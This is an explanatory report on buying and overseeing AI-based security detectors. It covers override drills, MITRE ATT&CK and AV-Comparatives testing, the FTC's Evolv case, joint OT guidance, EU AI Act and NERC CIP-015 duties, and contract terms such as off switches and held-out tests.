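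Training alone would leave the alert and its cancellation in separate messages. A safer design would replace the original image with a cancellation notice on every recipient's screen. It would also require the officer or dispatcher to check the alert's status with the safety department before sending anyone. Reviewers can also be wrong, so a principal who sees a gun the reviewers missed must be able to challenge the cancellation. The district now tells administrators with concerns to contact its safety director or director of schools directly. If someone reopens an alert, the police should learn that reviewers had cancelled it and why that person disagrees.

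Low precision makes it more important that each cancellation reaches everyone who might act. According to the Banner, the Inspector General found that fewer than 1% of the district's alerts required a call to law enforcement. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* reports that the lawsuit describes more than 99% as false positives. These statements differ slightly, since an alert about an officer's own gun would be correct but need no response. Either way, staff have to cancel nearly every alert.

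### A drill that tests the override

A useful drill starts with a wrong action that staff have to discover for themselves. At the laptop's company, the organisers could start an unannounced inventory job on healthy laptops one night and let the detector disconnect them. A manager who knows about the drill stands by to stop it, and the organisers leave out any machine whose loss could do harm. The log might look like this:

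| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:10 a.m. | The system disconnects the first laptop |
| 2:13 a.m. | It reaches its limit of ten and pages the analyst on duty |
| 2:21 a.m. | The analyst opens the alerts |
| 2:33 a.m. | The analyst recognises the inventory job and rejects the alerts |
| 2:35 a.m. | The analyst tries to switch off automatic response but lacks permission |
| 2:58 a.m. | A manager answers the phone and grants permission |
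| 3:01 a.m. | Automatic response is off |
| 3:20 a.m. | The last laptop is back online |

Switching off automatic response took 51 minutes, 23 of which the analyst spent waiting for permission. Giving the person on duty that permission in advance would save more time than teaching analysts to read alerts faster.

The organisers should also check whether the decision reached everyone. Five minutes after the analyst rejects the alerts, they can ask each recipient whether the threat is still active. In a school, someone could pretend to have missed the cancellation and phone the resource officer, to see whether the officer checks the alert's status. The police commander and the dispatch centre must know about such a drill beforehand, so that no armed officers respond.

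The second half of the drill tests the fallback. Staff pause the detector, and the organisers rerun 20 staged attacks that the detector has recently faced. If the detector caught 17 of them and the fallback catches nine, staff have to watch for the attacks the fallback missed by other means during a real pause. The organisers should then confirm that the pause appeared in the separate log, that somebody outside the shift received the message, and that the detector resumed on time.

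A plant can run the same exercise on a simulator or a test rig, with control-room staff working from gauges and manual valves for an hour. During a drill on the running plant, the detector should recommend actions but not take them. Some drills should include a correct alert, because staff may learn to override the detector without checking if it is wrong in every exercise.

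## What buyers can demand: product tests, guidance, law and contracts

An operator can authorise its own staff to switch off automatic response, but it depends on the vendor for a working off switch, held-out test results and notice of model changes. The operator has the most influence over these before it signs a contract. Public product tests can help it decide which vendors to talk to. Government guidance suggests what to ask for, but the law requires only a little of it.

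### How MITRE tests commercial products

The best-known public test is ATT&CK Evaluations, run by MITRE, a US not-for-profit that operates research centres for the government. MITRE also maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of the tactics and techniques that real attackers use. The tested products mostly monitor individual computers, and many now also cover e-mail, sign-ins and cloud services.

Trifiletti's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* describes how MITRE prepares a round of tests. Analysts choose a known group of attackers and study its malware and methods. Another team then builds the tools and attacks a made-up organisation's network in the same way, from the break-in to the theft of data. A third team works out what a good product should notice at each point. Vendors enter voluntarily, and MITRE publishes all the results.

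MITRE divides the attack into small steps and records how the product responded to each. Suppose an intruder runs a program that lists every machine on the network. One product may record nothing, another may log the event where an analyst could find it later, and a third may raise an alert that names the technique. IT-Administrator's *EDR und XDR*, an analysis in the German trade press, counts only the two most informative levels of response as detections, because only those alerts tell staff what the intruder is trying to do.

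MITRE publishes counts for each step but no scores or rankings. Someone else, usually the vendor, therefore calculated any percentage in an advertisement, and the result depends on which levels they counted. In the 2021 round, one step could produce several detections, so a careless calculation could give a detection rate above 100%.

Vendors know months in advance which group MITRE will imitate, so they can adjust their products for it before the test, and they can adjust them again during it. In the 2024 round, according to Palo Alto Networks' *MITRE ATT&CK 2024*, vendors could change their settings and repeat steps on an optional fourth day, and MITRE marked the detections they gained that way. Such a detection shows that engineers who know the attack can make the product catch it, but a customer's staff won't have that knowledge during a real intrusion. Sophos advertises "100% detection"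 in the 2025 round and explains in a footnote that the figure comes from the run with changed settings.

### How false positives entered the test

Until 2023, MITRE measured only detection, so a product that raised an alert for everything would have had a perfect result. In 2024 it added harmless activity to test for false alarms. According to MITRE, William Booth, who ran the evaluations, said some vendors had detected 100% of the attack steps with a false-positive rate of 90%.

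How vendors prepared may explain some of this. According to Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE's stresstest?* (2025), some vendors chose settings that suited MITRE's criteria and turned all kinds of background noise into alerts. IT-Administrator cites the research firm Forrester's calculation that one product raised more than a million alerts across three scenarios. Such settings would have made the product's detection count look good, but no security team could work with them.

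The test also includes too little harmless activity to estimate a false-positive rate. If a product flagged none of 30 harmless actions, its true rate could still be almost 10% at 95% confidence. The ten-person team in the earlier example needed a rate of about 0.011%. A product that passes this part of the test may therefore still produce far too many alerts on the buyer's network, although failing it does show a problem.

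### The 2025 round

MITRE (2025) published the results of its seventh Enterprise round in December 2025. For the tests, MITRE imitated Scattered Spider, a criminal group that tricks its way past sign-in checks and exploits cloud services, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese state-sponsored espionage group. This was its first round to include attacks on cloud infrastructure, and 11 vendors took part.

IT-Administrator recounted the results, leaving out detections that appeared only after a change of settings:

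| | Scattered Spider | Mustang Panda | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack steps | 62 | 28 | 90 |
| Steps detected by the median product | 21 (34%) | 19 (68%) | 33 (37%) |

The medians don't add up because a different product can be in the middle of each list. Three products detected 89 or 90 steps with no false alarms, and the weakest product detected ten. One product detected 23 of the 28 Mustang Panda steps and none of the 62 Scattered Spider steps, so a buyer would learn very little about either kind of attack from its total.

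Techzine gives the average 2025 result as almost 100%. It doesn't explain how it calculated that figure, but including stored log entries and detections gained by changing settings could produce a result that high. The stricter count is more useful to an operator whose staff can't reconfigure the product during an attack.

The 40 false alarms in the strict count were also unevenly spread across products. One product with good detection raised 12, and two with below-average detection raised nine each. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* reports that CrowdStrike, Cybereason and ESET raised only a handful of alerts per scenario because they grouped related alerts into cases, while Sophos and Trend Micro raised hundreds. Many of those hundreds had low or medium severity, so analysts may never see some of them.

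MITRE ran separate tests of whether products could block attacks. One of these tests contained only harmless activity, and Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos each blocked some of it. MITRE dropped another test, in which an attacker tampered with the trust settings between sign-in systems, because it was too hard to tell the attack from legitimate administration. Analysts have to make that distinction in their daily work, so a buyer could include the same situation in its own trial.

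CrowdStrike (2025) claims 100% detection, 100% protection and no false positives. A Forrester analyst quoted by SecurityWeek distrusts any claim of 100%, and suspects vendors of showing only favourable parts of the results or using unrealistic settings. This criticism seems too sweeping for 2025, when three products came close to a perfect result even in the strict count. However, the test network lacked the ageing systems and years of accumulated exceptions that cause much of the trouble in a real company.

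### Why large vendors withdrew

About 30 vendors took part in the MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Microsoft announced its withdrawal in June 2025, and SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks followed in September. All three said they wanted to focus on product development. Selvaraj (2025), in *Microsoft's participation in MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations*, wrote that the decision would let Microsoft put all its resources into its security programme and new products.

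Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, acknowledged that taking part in the evaluations takes a lot of staff time. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025), he also said that MITRE tries to make each round harder and sometimes misjudges the difficulty. A forum in which vendors helped plan the test had lapsed. A product manager at another vendor pointed to the alert counts that MITRE began recording in 2024, which are hard to tune for. Igal Gofman, an engineering director at CrowdStrike, which stayed in, called the evaluations "vendor theater" that used up resources for publicity.

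There is little evidence that fear of a poor result was the reason. Microsoft was still using its 2024 result in its marketing that December, and Palo Alto Networks says it had scored 100% in two earlier rounds. Lack of resources can't be the whole explanation for Palo Alto Networks either, because a year later it joined a new six-month test. Poireault (2026), in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*, reports that the British laboratory SE Labs is running that test, called PIVOT, and that CrowdStrike, Sophos, Fortinet and Broadcom are also taking part. Analysts from Gartner and Forrester will check the evidence before SE Labs publishes the results, which it expects to do in January 2027.

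MITRE (2026) has since set up an advisory council to support ATT&CK in the long term, and it planned to revive the vendor forum for the 2026 round. Buyers can infer nothing about a product from its vendor's absence from the 2025 round. IT-Administrator suggests asking for proof of any independent effectiveness test from the past three years, without insisting on a particular laboratory or result.

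### Replayed methods and new attacks

A good MITRE result is evidence that a product can recognise a particular group's methods when its vendor has had months to prepare. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evals* calls this the minimum to expect from a security product. The result is still useful because most intruders reuse familiar methods, and a vendor has little excuse if its product misses a well-documented group.

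Detecting all 90 steps doesn't show how a product would respond to a method nobody has documented. One product may have a hand-written rule for each step, and another may have learned what normal activity looks like. Both could detect all 90, but the rules might catch nothing if the next intruder worked differently. Zaro's results on altered attacks suggest the same caution, since models that resisted disguised versions of known attacks often missed attack families left out of their training.

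The 90 steps also come from only two campaigns, so they amount to a sample of two as evidence about attackers in general. A product that recognises an intruder's main tool may detect a dozen of the steps for that one reason.

A vendor could make the test more informative by also entering the version of its product that existed before MITRE named the groups, with its rules and models frozen. The difference between the two versions' results would show how much the preparation helped. Buyers can run a similar check by taking a version released before a new attack was documented, reproducing the attack on a test network, and seeing what the product catches.

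### How AV-Comparatives differs

AV-Comparatives, an Austrian laboratory, follows a similar approach but decides which products pass. For its detection test, published in May (AV-Comparatives, 2026), it ran a 14-stage attack with the products' blocking functions switched off, so that an early block couldn't hide how well a product would have detected the later stages. It recorded whether each stage raised an immediate alert or only left data for an analyst to find, and it included harmless administrative work to see how much noise the products made.

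The laboratory names only the nine products that passed, so a buyer can't tell whether a missing product failed or never entered. MITRE publishes weak results too, which makes its data more useful for comparing products, though harder to read. The number of passes means little without the number of products tested. AV-Comparatives' *Toughest Test Yet* (2026) does give both for a separate test that September, in which 11 of 14 products passed.

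Palo Alto Networks and Fortinet passed the May test but did not take part in MITRE's 2025 round, so a buyer who accepted only MITRE results would have excluded them.

### The FTC's case against Evolv

Independent tests are much scarcer for other kinds of detectors, and buyers may have only the vendor's claims to rely on. In November 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against deceptive advertising, took action against Evolv Technologies, a maker of walk-through weapons scanners. Evolv had sold its Express scanner to hundreds of schools. It advertised that the scanner used AI to find weapons while ignoring harmless belongings, and was more accurate, faster and cheaper to run than a metal detector.

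The FTC alleged that these claims were false or unsupported. It said scanners in schools had missed weapons and flagged students' laptops, binders and water bottles. In October 2022, someone stabbed a student with a seven-inch knife that had passed through a scanner undetected. The school then raised the scanner's sensitivity, and its false-alarm rate rose to 50%.

The school faced the same trade-off as any operator that lowers a detector's threshold. A vendor that promises to find weapons and ignore harmless belongings therefore needs to give its detection and false-alarm rates at the same setting. If the 50% refers to everyone who passed through, a school with 1,000 unarmed students would have to check about 500 bags every morning.

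Evolv settled without paying a fine, and no court ruled on the allegations. The company said the inquiry concerned its past marketing language, not the value of its system. The settlement bars Evolv from misrepresenting how well its products detect weapons, ignore harmless items or compare with metal detectors. It also required Evolv to let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023.

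The case shows that a regulator will challenge detection claims, even if the vendor attributes the performance to AI. But only schools that had signed within a 15-month period got the right to cancel, and it came more than a year after the last of those contracts was signed. The settlement gave no such right to stadiums, hospitals and other customers, who had to rely on their own contracts.

### Joint guidance for plants

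The most detailed official advice on operational technology is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published on 3 December 2025. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre led the work and issued it with the US National Security Agency's AI security centre, the FBI, and the national cybersecurity agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

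The document is voluntary, and its issuers state that it overrides no existing law. Six companies, including the security vendors Darktrace, Nozomi Networks and Palo Alto Networks, contributed to it along with Australian infrastructure organisations. The vendors' involvement may help explain why it sets no minimum detection rate, though plants differ so much that a single figure would make little sense anyway.

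CISA and its partners group their advice under four principles: understand AI, decide whether the plant needs it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely. They tell operators to check whether an established technology would do the job before considering a more complex one. One of NSA's (2025) conditions for using AI is that it has clear benefits that outweigh the risks. One way to follow this advice is to compare the AI system with PCA and limit alarms in an acceptance test.

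**False positives and base rates.** Operators should know how many false positives and false negatives to expect, and how the false positives compare with the base rate of true positives. A vendor's false-positive rate alone isn't enough for this comparison, as the example network showed. In a fictional purchase of a maintenance system, the agencies also require that false alarms be rare and include enough context for staff to act on them.

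**Disabling AI features.** Contracts should specify the conditions under which certain AI features can be switched on or off, and give the operator control over them. Vendors increasingly build AI into ordinary plant equipment, some of which needs an internet connection to work, so an operator might otherwise be unable to switch off the AI without losing the device. CISA and its partners also suggest asking whether the product can run on site without constant access to the vendor's cloud.

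**Vendor notification.** Vendors usually tell customers about security flaws in their products. The agencies want AI vendors to also disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Under a contract with this requirement, a vendor that learned its detector had disconnected healthy controllers at one plant would have to warn its other customers, even if no attacker was involved and the software was working as designed.

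**Returning to non-AI systems.** The agencies leave each operator to set the limits at which a plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. They also want operators to add AI failures, and the steps for bypassing or replacing the AI, to their existing safety and incident procedures.

**Human approval.** If an AI system only makes recommendations, staff can handle its advice through the plant's normal process for approving changes. If it can alter the control logic, the agencies recommend safety limits, independent sensor readings or other points at which a person has to step in. In either case, the agencies hold people responsible for safety.

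**Explanation tools.** The agencies encourage operators to explore models and tools that make AI decisions easier to understand, and to request documentation of how the system reaches its outputs. But they call it "an open question" whether explanation techniques are adequate for operational technology. Fung and colleagues found that even the best detector usually ranked the wrong device first, which supports that doubt.

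The agencies also advise operators to send data out of the plant network to the AI system, so that the AI system doesn't need permanent access to the plant. An intruder who took over the detector would then have no direct path to the pumps. This design suits a detector that only raises alerts. A detector that also blocks connections inside the plant needs access to the plant network, which is another drawback of giving it that authority.

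### Rules that bind

**The EU AI Act** imposes the most detailed duties, but only on systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure throughout their life. Providers must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions, but the Act sets no minimum accuracy for detectors. Under Article 14, the systems must be designed so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them safely.

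Under Article 26, organisations that use a high-risk system must follow its instructions and assign oversight to competent, trained people with the necessary authority. They must monitor how the system works, suspend it if it presents a serious enough risk, and keep any logs they control for at least six months. An operator whose analyst had to wait for permission to switch off a response, as in the earlier drill, would struggle to show that the analyst had the necessary authority.

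These articles do not apply to many security detectors. The high-risk list includes safety components in the management of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but Recital 55, which explains that category, excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. It gives water pressure monitoring as an example of a safety component.

A program that searches a waterworks' network traffic for intruders therefore seems to be excluded. A detector that reads pressures and warns of both attacks and dangerous faults is harder to classify, because its purpose isn't solely cybersecurity. A recital guides interpretation but isn't binding, and much depends on the purpose the vendor states. A buyer should ask the vendor for its classification and reasons in writing, especially if the vendor advertises safety benefits that the legal documents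 leave out.

These duties were to apply to critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force a few days earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, the date is now 2 August 2028. An operator that signs a three-year contract before its duties apply may need the vendor's help to comply partway through, so the contract should cover that help.

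**NERC CIP-015-1** is a mandatory standard for power grids in the United States, written by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) and approved by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) in June 2025. Earlier standards concentrated on the boundary of a protected network. This one requires certain grid operators to collect data on traffic inside the network, detect anomalous activity, and evaluate it to decide what to do. They must also protect data about anomalies from tampering and keep it while they investigate.

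Operators of the more important control centres have until October 2028 to comply, and other covered sites have until October 2030. FERC also told NERC to extend the standard to some systems outside the protected network that control access to it, and gave NERC a year to propose the change.

CIP-015 doesn't require AI or set a detection rate. A grid operator could comply with hand-written rules, and an auditor can confirm that the operator has a working process without establishing that it catches attacks. So a vendor's promise of "CIP-015 compliance" doesn't replace any of the tests in the earlier sections.

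**NIST's Cyber AI Profile** is non-binding guidance that applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. NIST published a preliminary draft in December 2025 and took comments until the end of January 2026, ahead of a fuller draft. The part on defence is the most relevant to detectors, and operators that already organise their security around the framework can use that part as a checklist. Because the draft's wording may change, copying a specific requirement into a contract is safer than citing the draft.

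### Turning requirements into contract terms

For a detector that counts solely as cybersecurity, a contract may be the only enforceable source of most of these rights. Small operators have little power to change a large vendor's standard terms, but they can consider the terms when choosing a vendor, or buy jointly with other operators. Some vendors will object to the cost of held-out tests, but one test per model version is enough for all customers.

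A performance guarantee needs to allow for chance variation in test results. Suppose the contract adopts the earlier minimum of 48 detections in 60 staged attacks per quarter. A detector that still catches 85% of attacks would miss that minimum in two consecutive quarters only about 1% of the time, while one whose true rate had dropped to 75% would do so about 59% of the time. The contract could therefore require the vendor to investigate after one failure and let the operator end the contract after two in a row.

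The periods and amounts in the table are examples to adapt.

| Term | What to ask for | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Right to test | Permission to stage attacks, hire outside testers and share the results with regulators and other customers; final payment only after the acceptance test | Run the test on recordings that the vendor hasn't seen |
| Held-out attack results | The detection rate for each attack family left out of training, at the operator's own false-positive rate, with the number of attacks and the result for every random seed | Add an unpublished attack from a recent exercise and compare |
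| Logs | Scores, thresholds, model versions and automatic actions, kept for at least a year in a format that other software can read | Export one week and reconstruct an alert without the vendor's product |
| Notice of model changes | Fourteen days' notice of any change to the model, threshold or features; notice within a day of faults found at other customers | Rescore stored events every day |
| Control of updates | The right to delay, stage, refuse and reverse each type of update, including detection content, with a faster route for emergencies | Delay and reverse one update of each type on test machines |
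| Ability to disable | Separate switches for automatic response and for each AI feature, which work without the vendor or an internet connection and leave recording on | Use every switch in a drill |
| Exit | The right to leave after repeated test failures or false performance claims; export of logs, rules and analysts' labels; deletion of the operator's data and disclosure of any models trained on it; 90 days of support | Export everything once a year, and run the replacement alongside the old detector before the contract ends |
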